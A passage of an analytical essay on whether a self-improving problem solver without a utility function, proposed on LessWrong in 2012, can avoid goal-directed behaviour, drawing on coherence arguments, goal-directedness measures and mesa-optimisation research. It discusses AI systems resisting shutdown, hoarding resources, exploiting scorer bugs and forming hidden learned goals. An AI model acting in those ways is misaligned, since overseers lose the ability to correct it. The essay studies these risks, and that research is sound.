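# Can AI designs that do not maximise utility avoid goal-directed behaviour?

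## The proposal: a self-improving problem solver with no utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that a decision-maker can rank outcomes and weigh risks. A utility maximiser chooses the action it expects to give the highest average utility. Economists developed both ideas to describe consistent choice under uncertainty, and many writers on artificial intelligence adopted them as a model of advanced machines. Much of the early literature on the dangers of AI rests on that model and focuses mainly on the danger of a machine that maximises the wrong thing very competently.

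A program can solve problems, and even rewrite itself to solve them better, without anyone giving it an objective to pursue. A fixed piece of code tests each rewrite on a set of problems and keeps it only if it scores better. The dispute is over whether such a system can avoid goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that steers towards an outcome and adapts its means when circumstances change. In February 2012 a user of LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI risk, published a design of this kind and argued that it was safe. The post drew little attention at the time. Unlike more famous arguments, it comes with code, so a reader can check its claims against a definite system.

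### Why anyone expected maximisers

A utility function, unlike a ranking of preferences, lets a program weigh how good a result is against how likely it is. Suppose a game-playing program assigns a utility of 10 to a win at chess, 4 to a win at checkers and 0 to a loss at either. It has a 30% chance of winning at chess and a 90% chance at checkers. Chess is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average and checkers 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so a program that maximises utility plays checkers. If practice raises its chance of winning at chess to 40%, chess is worth 4 and the program switches. A ranking with chess wins first and checkers wins second could not settle either choice, because it does not specify how much better a chess win is.

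The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used chess and checkers to argue that a designer can leave a single goal implicit in the code, but a system with several conflicting goals needs some way to weigh them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) also argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions whatever design they started from. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives a short version of the reasoning. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round the loop for ever, using up time and energy and ending up no better off. Omohundro relied on a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which he took to show that an agent either behaves as if it maximises expected utility or leaves itself open to losses of this sort. Markets and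 natural selection act only against weaknesses that some rival already exploits. A machine that can inspect and edit its own code could look for all of its weaknesses in advance and remove them, and Omohundro argued that the limit of this process is a utility maximiser.

A robot that maximises the number of chess games it wins will resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while off, and it will gather resources, because they help with nearly anything. The step from the theorem to this prediction is open to doubt. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later assessment on LessWrong, observes that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. The argument has still lasted, and Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, takes up a version of it as a surprisingly simple way to make predictions about future AI.

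The argument in Omohundro's lecture starts by defining an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2012 that this definition assumes the conclusion. His complaint was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, and the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprinted the relevant part for discussion. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, leaving the user to take it or ask for another. He called such software a "tool" because it calculates which action would maximise some parameter and displays the result, whereas an "agent" also carries the action out. Karnofsky saw no reason why self-improvement should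 turn tools into agents, since a tool could be put through an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a better tool. He did not say how to build one, though the LessWrong post from February had already tried to.

### The four parts of the design

The author, who wrote under the name jacobt, first sketched the idea in a comment on the forum, asking why anyone would give a utility function to an AI that only has to solve optimisation problems. The full version followed in *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (jacobt, 2012), dated 26 February 2012 on LessWrong's index page *Oracle AI*. An oracle AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. Many oracle proposals start with a powerful and possibly hostile AI and try to confine it. jacobt wanted to start with something harmless and keep it harmless as it grew.

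The design has four parts:

- a set of training problems, covering a wide range of what people would like the system to solve;
- a solver, the program that takes a problem and returns an answer (the post calls it the optimizer);
- a scorer, fixed code that grades any proposed solver on the training problems;
- a loop that keeps running the solver on the task of writing a better solver.

Programmers write the first version of the solver, called the seed. After that, only the solver changes, while the problems, the scorer and the loop stay as written.

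All four rely on a small procedure that runs a program in a sandbox and counts its steps. It takes source code, an input and a step limit. If the program finishes within the limit, the procedure returns the output and the number of steps used; otherwise it returns nothing. In the post's example, the procedure runs a function that adds 5 to its input, with an input of 4 and a limit of 1,000 steps, and returns 9 and a count of 3 steps. If a program is stuck in an infinite loop, the procedure returns nothing.

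In this scheme, a problem consists of an answer checker and a price per step. The checker is a short program that reads a proposed answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. The post's example is a subset-sum problem, which asks for a selection from a list of numbers that adds up to zero. The list is 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9, and an answer names positions in the list, counting from zero. The answer "0,1,2,4" picks out 4, 5, −3 and −6, which sum to zero, so the checker returns 1. The post mistakenly gives "0,1,3,4" as its sample answer, but this picks out 4, 5, −5 and −6, which sum to −2 and score 0. The checker also accepts some answers that aren't valid selections, because the code doesn't stop an answer from using the same position twice. For example, "2,2,2,5" scores 1 by taking −3 three times and adding 9.

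A solver's score on one problem is the checker's output minus a penalty of 0.000001 per step, and never less than zero. A solver that finds a right answer in 2,000 steps scores 1 − 0.002 = 0.998. One that needs 400,000 steps scores 0.6, and at a million steps the machinery cuts the run off and the score is zero. With six numbers there are only 63 possible selections, so a solver can try them all and still score close to 1. With twenty numbers there are 1,048,575, and a solver that tries them one at a time may run out of steps before it finds one that works. Checking an answer still only requires adding up at most twenty numbers, and the design depends on checking being this much easier than finding.

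A solver's input is the problem, including the source code of the answer checker. It can recognise a familiar type of problem from that code and apply a special method, or it can run the checker on trial answers and keep the best one. jacobt did not specify the seed's methods and said that writing a good seed is very hard, as it would be for any self-improving AI.

The scorer then grades the solver as a whole. Write p₁ to p_N for its scores on the N training problems and L for the length of its source code after compression. The formula is

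score = max(0, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N − 0.1 × L) / N)

The term 0.1 × L is the complexity penalty, meant to prevent overfitting, which here means doing well on the training problems by methods that work on nothing else. Without the penalty, as jacobt noted, the highest-scoring solver would be a list of the best known answers to the training problems. Such a list would be useless on new problems. It would also be long, whereas a general method may be short, so penalising length should favour the general method.

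The loop uses the scorer as another answer checker. It builds a problem that amounts to "write a solver that this scorer grades highly" and gives it to the current solver. If the solver returns a program in time, the scorer grades both the new program and the current solver. If the new program gets a strictly higher grade, it replaces the current solver at once. A tie, a lower grade or running out of time counts as a failure. People can also submit rewrites on the same terms.

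The first attempt gets a budget of 1 ÷ 0.000001 steps, which is a million. After every failure the loop halves the price per step, which doubles the budget. Ten consecutive failures bring it to about a billion steps, and twenty to about a trillion (1,000,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 × 10¹²). On a machine that runs a billion steps a second, the attempt after twenty failures could last about 17 minutes, and the attempt after forty could last 35 years. A success resets the budget to a million. This suits a search of unknown difficulty, because the loop can find easy improvements in few steps and keeps extending the search for hard ones.

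Two features of the loop are important to the safety argument. The first is greedy acceptance: the loop keeps a rewrite only if it scores better now, and gives no credit for making the next rewrite easier. The second is that the solver does not see its own source code, so it has to write each new solver in full from the scorer's specification alone. jacobt thought that a practical version might let the solver build on the current best program, but did not know of a good theory for scoring such incremental changes.

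The code is a sketch and would not run as printed, because the scorer passes two of its arguments in the wrong order. This error does not affect the paper's reasoning.

### What the design covers, and its author's doubts

The system handles only problems whose answers a program can check quickly, the best-known class of which is NP. The examples jacobt listed were protein folding, proving mathematical statements, and designing hardware or software to a formal specification. Inventions also qualify if there is a model of physics to test them against. So does much of scientific inference, when it is framed as a search for the model that best balances simplicity against fit to the data, with a limit on the model's running time. In jacobt's view, a system that did well at all of these would deserve to be called an oracle with general intelligence. The design does not cover questions with no quick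 check, and jacobt had no method for extending it to them. One example is "How should society be organised?", since the value of an answer depends on whose values are used to judge it.

The argument for self-improvement is that writing a better solver is itself a problem with a checkable answer, so a solver that does well on a wide range of problems should do well on this one, particularly if its training set includes other programming tasks. Each improved solver is then better at writing the next one. jacobt expected this process to continue up to a very high limit if software was the bottleneck, and suggested that the solver could then design better chips for itself.

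The post opens with a warning not to try this at home. The 0.1 in the complexity penalty is a placeholder. Too high a penalty would make the solver simple and stupid, and too low a penalty would let it overfit. jacobt suggested tuning the figure by checking gains on held-out problems, which the solver has not seen, but was not sure that any good balance exists. jacobt also did not know how much greedy acceptance would limit progress. Because the loop accepts only improvements, it might get stuck on a solver that no single step can improve, even if much better solvers exist.

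A more serious concern was bugs in the scorer. Suppose it grades a program too highly whenever the program reads memory in some odd pattern. A rewrite that happens to use the pattern will win, and later rewrites will be full of pointless memory accesses. jacobt thought that this alone would do little harm. But the complexity penalty could increase the harm, because a short general instruction to do whatever raises the score variable may take less code than a long specific trick. In the worst case, the only way to raise the variable might involve acting unethically on the internet. jacobt thought this unlikely, since a program with that much control could presumably just overwrite the variable. As a safeguard, he proposed cutting the machine off from the internet, physically if necessary, until it had produced its answer.

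The biggest danger, jacobt thought, was misuse by people. A sufficiently good solver could be used to design weapons as easily as medicines, and criminals who got hold of the seed could run it on stolen computers and improve it faster than its makers. For this reason jacobt favoured a private project, while admitting that an open one that paid for accepted improvements would probably make the fastest progress.

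The safety claim depends on the seed, the first solver the system is given. In notes added to the original comment, jacobt told readers not to use a possibly unfriendly AI as the seed. Programmers should write it themselves, in good faith, to do well on the training problems. When a commenter asked what would happen if the seed were an AI that understood the whole set-up and had aims of its own, jacobt again advised against building a seed with drives related to the outside world. The design has no defence against a hostile seed, and jacobt claimed only that a system that starts without goals will not acquire them.

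By May 2012, jacobt, who had proposed the design, was more modest about it. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, jacobt called it "definitely flawed" but still a sketch of what a self-improving tool could look like, and added that such a tool might be easier to build than an agent.

### The safety claim as six premises

jacobt supported the claim with a thought experiment. You are locked in a room with a stack of problems, and for each one you solve, ten lives are saved and you get a year of happiness. One of the problems is to write the code for your successor, who will face the same stack. You will die once you have solved the problems and had your reward, before the successor exists, and nothing it does will affect anything you care about. You have every reason to make the successor good at the problems and no reason to give it any other quality.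 There is also no point in slipping something into your other answers to help it along. The solver, jacobt argued, is in essentially this position.

The story is persuasive within its limits, but it uses a person with wishes to represent a program that supposedly has none. It also doesn't separate the steps of the argument, and jacobt never listed them individually. The six premises below, and their numbering, are a reconstruction from the post, the earlier comment and jacobt's replies to readers.

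1. **What maximises no utility function is not goal-directed.** The original comment called the design completely safe on the ground that it does not operate using utility functions. That inference needs a link between having no utility function and having no goals, and this premise supplies it.

2. **The score only filters rewrites, and nothing inside the solver pursues it.** The loop compares two grades and keeps the better program. The post insists that the score is not a utility function, because the system improves it only by greedy steps and makes no long-range plan to raise it.

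3. **The complexity penalty removes code that does not earn score.** Instructions for doing harm would make a solver longer without helping it on the training problems. A version without them would therefore get a higher grade and replace it.

4. **Greedy acceptance rules out long-term plans.** A plan usually means giving something up now for a larger gain later. The loop rejects any rewrite that gives something up now, and the methods that produce rewrites have themselves survived only by making immediate gains.

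5. **Only solving the problems can satisfy a fixed, isolated scorer.** The solver cannot edit the scorer, and persuading the operators of something earns no marks. The post is less confident here than the premise is, since it allows for bugs. It falls back on isolation, so that a solver which exploits a bug yields a bad answer and not a dangerous one.

6. **A solver without goals stays without goals through rewriting and use.** jacobt's reason was inheritance: people who wanted only a good problem solver wrote the seed, the seed writes a successor for the same purpose, and so on down the line. "Use" belongs in the premise because the point of the system is to give the finished solver new problems, and people will act on its answers.

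The argument depends on some premises more than others. If premise 1 is false, the lack of a utility function, which gave the proposal its appeal, is not evidence of safety, and the argument must rely on the details of how the loop selects programs. Premises 2 to 5 concern those details and depend on one another. For example, the complexity penalty protects against harmful code only while such code earns no score, so premise 3 is no stronger than premise 5. Premise 6 covers the longest period and has the least support in the design, since the code tests whether a new solver scores better than the old one but not whether it has goals.

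## Maximising utility and being goal-directed are different properties

Premise 1 holds that anything that does not maximise a utility function is not goal-directed. Readers of *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* argued over a similar point in the comments. One doubted that the system should count as an AI, because it had no goals and did not behave like an agent. Another answered that achieving an optimisation target is already goal-directed behaviour. The reply was that the solver would do nothing else to achieve its target, any more than an existing compiler would, and it cited an essay about a robot that fires a laser at anything blue its camera picks up. The robot is only following a rule about pixels, although it seems to have the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world.

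In a further comment, someone welcomed the design because its goals concerned abstract mathematical questions and might never grow into caring about "our universe". Someone else said the label mattered because an oracle that behaves as an agent is unsafe to ask anything, since it might turn the planet into computing hardware to work out the answer. The response was that "behaves as an agent" and "cares about our universe" meant the same thing here, so the two did not disagree in substance. This settled what the danger would be, but left open whether a target concerning a puzzle is a goal, which depends on what "goal-directed" means.

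### Describability, search and pursuit

A system can be described as a utility maximiser if its behaviour maximises some utility function, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to that function.

A program searches when it generates possible answers to a single problem, compares them by some standard and returns the best it has found.

A system pursues an outcome when it steers things outside the problem it is solving towards that outcome, across a series of problems or situations, and changes its method when one fails. People who worry about goal-directed machines fear this pursuit because it gives a system a use for resources and a reason to stay switched on.

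| | Describable as a maximiser | Searches within a problem | Pursues outcomes across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Barely: it holds a temperature by one fixed means |
| Compiler | Yes | Sometimes, among equivalent versions of a program | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Only on the board, within a game |
| 2012 solver | Yes | Yes | Nothing in the design calls for it |

If someone opens a window, a thermostat runs the heater for longer, which looks like persistence, but if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps switching on the broken heater. An optimising compiler may try several arrangements of the same instructions and keep the fastest, but it doesn't close other programs to make its output run faster. A chess engine adapts to every reply its opponent makes, and a strong one finds routes to a win that no human would, but those routes consist only of moves on the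 board. Chess engines became superhuman without starting to kill other processes to free up memory.

The solver resembles the chess engine, except that each puzzle is shorter than a game of chess. It may search hard for a subset that sums to zero, but the run then ends and the next puzzle starts afresh. Writing a better solver is another puzzle of this kind. The loop around the solver differs slightly because it carries the best program forward from run to run and doubles the budget after every failure. Together, the loop and solver push a number upwards over a long period and try harder when they get stuck. But they have only one way of trying harder, just as the thermostat has only one way of heating a room, and the number they push upwards is inside the machine.

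### How any behaviour can maximise utility

Omohundro argued that rational agents would maximise utility, and that utility maximisers would be dangerous. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher later at Google DeepMind, disputed the inference from utility maximisation to danger. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) sets out Shah's argument in order to answer it.

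Take any system and write down its policy, the rule that fixes which action it takes after each possible history. A history here is everything that has happened so far. Then define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises U. The construction needs a change when runs can differ in length. Suppose the policy leads to a shutdown after three steps, for a total of 3. A system that deviated at the third step and so kept running until the tenth would get 2 + 0 + 7 = 9, and the original policy would no longer be the best. Giving 0 for every step after a deviation fixes this, because the deviating system then gets only 2.

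Since the construction works for any policy, every behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. This includes behaviour that is not goal-directed in any ordinary sense, such as a robot twitching on the floor or an agent always choosing the option labelled "A". So maximising expected utility does not imply being goal-directed. Grace argues that this is more than a dispute about definitions. If "goal-directed" is defined broadly enough to cover all behaviour, then being goal-directed does not imply a threat to humanity, because not all behaviour is threatening.

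The trick relies on attaching utility to whole histories. Omohundro's traveller, who goes round a loop of three cities, loses out only if nothing matters except the final city and bank balance. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a customer who paid to fly to Paris and paid again to fly home. The customer wasn't exploited, because they wanted the trip. If utility could depend only on the state of the world at a single moment, going round in circles would again be a loss. But the theorem does not require that restriction, which would exclude things people value, such as having kept a promise.

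A common objection is that no realistic training process would produce a preference for going round in circles, because an environment that grades later results will penalise wasted effort. This is probably right, but it is a claim about training, and Shah's point was that the argument needs some such claim because the mathematics alone is not enough. He did not deny that people would build goal-directed systems. He expected a system with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because a function short enough to write down is likely to describe a recognisable aim.

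Shah aimed the construction at people who infer danger from utility maximisation, but it is just as much a problem for jacobt. It also gives the solver a utility function, which assigns 1 to printing exactly the answers it does print and 0 to anything else. If "maximises no utility function" means that a system's behaviour can't be described as maximising one, it is true of nothing, and premise 1 is empty. jacobt must have meant that the program neither contains nor consults a utility function. That is a fact about the code, and it may not tell us anything about how the program behaves.

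### Whether coherence pushes systems towards goals

Grace accepted that a coherent system could in principle do anything, but she objected that Shah had argued about what is logically possible when the practical question is what is likely. She also thought that looking coherent from outside was not enough, because coherence arguments, which include the traveller's loop, apply to a system's actual preferences and beliefs together with its behaviour.

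Grace's example is an imaginary Assistant-Bot that buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence. But suppose the bot has three preferences, for having a membership, having a better one and saving money, whose strengths vary from one comparison to the next. The bot then has a reason, by its own standards, to change. Grace compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other, one partner wants to drive to the mountains and the other to the sea. Both cars are stationary, but only the second couple has a conflict to settle, and their car will probably move.

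Grace then argues that settling such conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed. If a creature treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve rather than adopt an unrelated goal. It will also waste less by working against itself, and so move the world further in one direction. She presents these as plausible hypotheses and admits that nobody knows how strong this force is. Humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

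A follow-up page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists the conditions that must hold before the pressure towards coherence changes a system. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter and must prompt the system to become coherent, and the system must be able to alter its own preferences. The pressure does not apply to a system without preferences of the relevant kind.

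The 2012 solver seems exempt from this argument because it does not see its own source code and its seed has no preferences to reconcile. But Grace also names another route, which is pressure on the process that produces the system, including procedures that select for success. The loop is such a procedure. It penalises every step, so it will tend to discard a solver that undoes its own work halfway through a puzzle. The result should be a less wasteful puzzle-solver. Grace's argument does not show that this solver would have preferences about anything else, though it does not rule this out.

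Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected under Grace's post that nobody can yet say what it means for a real system to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which may help decide who needs treatment first but would teach someone building an artificial liver very little. Shah came closer to agreeing. He granted that a system that weakly has goals may come under pressure to have them strongly, but he doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would not care about anything, and jacobt's solver is meant to be such a system.

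The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023, arguing that the theorems do not even establish that incoherent agents lose out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Their theorem does not cover predictable losses, so a separate argument is needed to show that violating each axiom leads to them. Thornley argued that this fails for completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally.

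Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none when someone adds £10 to the Rome trip. It could swap Rome plus £10 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for plain Rome, and end up £10 worse off. It can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Rome plus £10, it would refuse plain Rome and keep Oslo. The agent avoids the loss even though no utility function over those holidays fits its preferences. It does have to remember what it has turned down, but that is easy enough for a machine.

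### What follows for premise 1

Having a utility function does not prove that a system is goal-directed. In the broad sense, everything has one, including a stone. A program with a utility function written into its code may just use it to calculate one number, display the result and stop. Karnofsky gives the example of Google Maps, which does this with routes.

The reverse inference, that a system which does not maximise utility is not goal-directed, fails as well, and jacobt needed it. Thornley's traveller can plan and book a holiday without having a utility function over holidays. In the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles, real people make choices that no utility function over the prizes can reproduce, yet they still pursue careers and vendettas for decades. A satisficer, which looks for a result that is good enough rather than the best, may also go to a lot of trouble to get it.

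AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is a cleaner case because it is a machine. Its policy network takes in a position and returns a move. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that this network plays at a high level even without the search that normally accompanies it. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its moves well. The network doesn't calculate expected utilities or consider alternatives several moves ahead, yet its play steers towards a win and adapts when the opponent does something unexpected.

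Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim. The solver may still lack goals, but showing that would require evidence from how it works or behaves. Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness using both kinds of evidence.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues built on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal plus the assumption that the system acts more or less optimally to reach it. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

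P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over the devices. In the general version, shorter descriptions get more weight. A falling stone comes out as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

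The paper's test case is a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device in this test chooses its next move based on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line through empty cells. If each step is the only best move towards the red balloon and useless for reaching the others, the paper's formulas give A ≈ 0.023 and D ≈ 0.0035, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87%. If the same ten steps lead away from every balloon, D is unchanged but A drops to about 0.0000015, and the probability falls to roughly 0.04%, even though the machinery inside the triangle could be identical in both cases.

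By this test a strong solver running on its puzzles would look like an agent, because "it finds answers that the checker accepts" is a much shorter description than its code. The complexity penalty has the opposite effect, because it keeps the code short and so shortens the description of the solver as a device. A solver that tries every answer in turn might be a borderline case, like the thermostat. The result also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who doesn't know how a laptop works may predict it best by assuming that it is being stubborn.

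MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the two-way choice with a scale. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function than by guessing at random. For each level of success that the system could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the best predictor of this kind:

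MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, π′ ranges over those maximally random policies, d is the choice the system makes at each decision, given what it knows, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average under π. The logarithms are natural.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move an 80% chance, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

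When the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of candidate functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with known and unknown utility functions on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. Scores fell towards zero as they made the moves more random. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the official goal also fell, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the path still led straight to the nearest target squares.

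The subset-sum puzzle from the 2012 post illustrates how MEG would score the solver. Of the 63 possible selections, four sum to zero. A solver that always returns one of these four selections has a score of ln 63 − ln 4 ≈ 2.76 with respect to the checker's verdict, out of a possible 4.14. MacDermott and colleagues prove that there is no goal-directedness without causal influence, so the solver's score is exactly zero with respect to anything its answers cannot affect. This formalises the comment about abstract mathematics and our universe. Once people build a protein or run a program that the solver has designed, its output affects the world, and the theorem no longer guarantees a score of zero.

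The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score when it is measured against its own outputs, which repeats Shah's construction. A system's score would be misleadingly low if it were steering towards something nobody had thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, which the system may still have. They also warn that scores can change when the system meets new situations.

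A weak system may fail at a task however hard it tries, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate ability from effort. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights lie between 5 and 10 cm. They estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on the parts of a task, such as measuring one block with a noisy instrument. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest of the four average 17 cm. A model that can measure perfectly but builds towers averaging 16 cm would score 0.5, because 16 cm is halfway between the two averages.

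The experiments, run in the spring of 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three to five blocks and 30 runs of each set-up. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor pair of towers anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The ranking of models was roughly the same across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that a model can have an ability without fully using it.

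A system that used its full ability on every puzzle would score close to 1, even if it also had another aim that it was not yet pursuing, because GD covers only the goal that the tester assigned. Everitt and colleagues state that they did not measure any goals a model might have of its own.

Researchers probably need to examine a model's internals to look for such goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate 300 grid mazes of different sizes and densities, ten times each. Its moves got worse as the mazes got harder, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on incidental features of the layout.

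When the way to the goal led through a locked door, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally good routes, it took the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71% against 76%). This may be because keys are usually worth having in the text the model learned from. Whatever the cause, the useless key influenced the model's behaviour. A test that recorded only success or failure in the mazes without a door would hardly have shown this, since the model still succeeded in 98.9% of them.

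Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs for detecting specific information in a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. As the model reasoned, the map became harder to recover and the next move became easier. These results come from one fairly small model on one kind of task. Researchers could use the same method on a solver built from a neural network, to look for traces of things that appear in no puzzle, such as the machine the solver runs on or the people who read its answers. They would have to guess what to look for, since a probe detects only what it was trained to detect.

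## A score that filters programs and a goal inside a program

Premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that the loop uses the score only to choose between finished programs, as jacobt's code shows. The second is that nothing inside the solver pursues the score, which does not follow from the first. A company that hires salespeople purely on their past sales can still end up with people who care about sales, commission, or beating a colleague.

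Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. Whether a system fits this definition depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by comparing possible caps. Describing the cap as maximising "behaving like a bottle cap" is as empty as Shah's construction. Most image classifiers resemble the cap, because training searched for numbers that give few errors and the classifier only applies them.

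Sometimes a training process finds a program that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose its outputs the mesa-objective, or learned goal. Programmers write the score but not the learned goal, which is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training.

The 2012 solver searches by design, with the answer checker as its objective. When the puzzle is to write a better solver, that checker is the scorer, so during that run the solver may be using the score itself to search for a high score. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Jacobt's purpose would be served by the weaker claim that the solver uses each checker for only one run and has no criterion of its own that outlasts the run. The design supports this claim, because a program that receives its objective with each problem has less need to contain a permanent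 one.

### Natural selection as an example

Natural selection has no goals, but it has produced some organisms that do, and their goals differ from the criterion it selects by. Organisms that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes, but nothing in this process represents the number of descendants or plans to increase it. Most of the resulting organisms, like the bottle cap, do not plan. A plant, for example, has a set of responses that worked for its ancestors. Humans do make plans, including some with no precedent in evolution, such as building a computer. Few people care how common their genes are. They care about food, company and sex, which used to lead reliably to descendants, and some decide not to have children.

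Readers of *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* raised the same case. One pointed out that brains evolved in small steps, each useful for some immediate problem, and ended up able to do calculus. Another said that people try to maximise the number of souls in heaven without ever having had a cue that anything exists outside the world they live in. This reader thought that hill climbing does not tend to produce sanity, and that you get "whatever works" instead.

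One counterexample is enough to refute the inference that a result has no aims because the score that selected it is only a filter. It is much weaker evidence about how often selection produces aims. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. They offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that selection can produce aims.

The analogy is weakest in what selection tests. An animal has to find food and avoid predators for years in the same world where it will later act on its aims, so lasting concerns about that world help it. The loop tests a solver on puzzles that end after at most a million steps, so concerns about anything else do not raise its score.

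Humans also had no easy way to represent the criterion that shaped them. Early humans could not tell from their senses that DNA existed, so they would have needed an inborn theory of genetics to care about spreading it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who does care about this. The child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more computation than caring directly about pain. The solver could represent its criterion more easily, because each puzzle comes with the source code of its checker.

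Evolution also differs in that it selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and think it favours compact, general methods such as search. Ordinary neural network training has no such funnel because it adjusts the network's parameters directly. jacobt's loop also acts directly on code, although its complexity penalty may similarly favour compact, general methods.

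Evolution and jacobt's loop also differ in how variations arise. Mutations are undirected, and useless ones can spread by luck. The reader who mentioned calculus thought this slack might have let traits develop before they were useful, whereas jacobt's loop allows no such slack. But the solver writes its own rewrites, so if it had an aim, that aim could influence what it wrote, while no gene can direct its own mutations in this way.

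### When selection favours a program that searches

Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to prepare a reply to each, and the best programs in 2019 combined trained judgement with an explicit search through possible moves. To explain the difference, Hubinger and colleagues measured optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining strategies. Reaching a given standard takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the program, or the program can supply them by searching once it is given the problem.

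Their toy model adds up the two contributions:

bits per problem = (P − f(x)) / N + x

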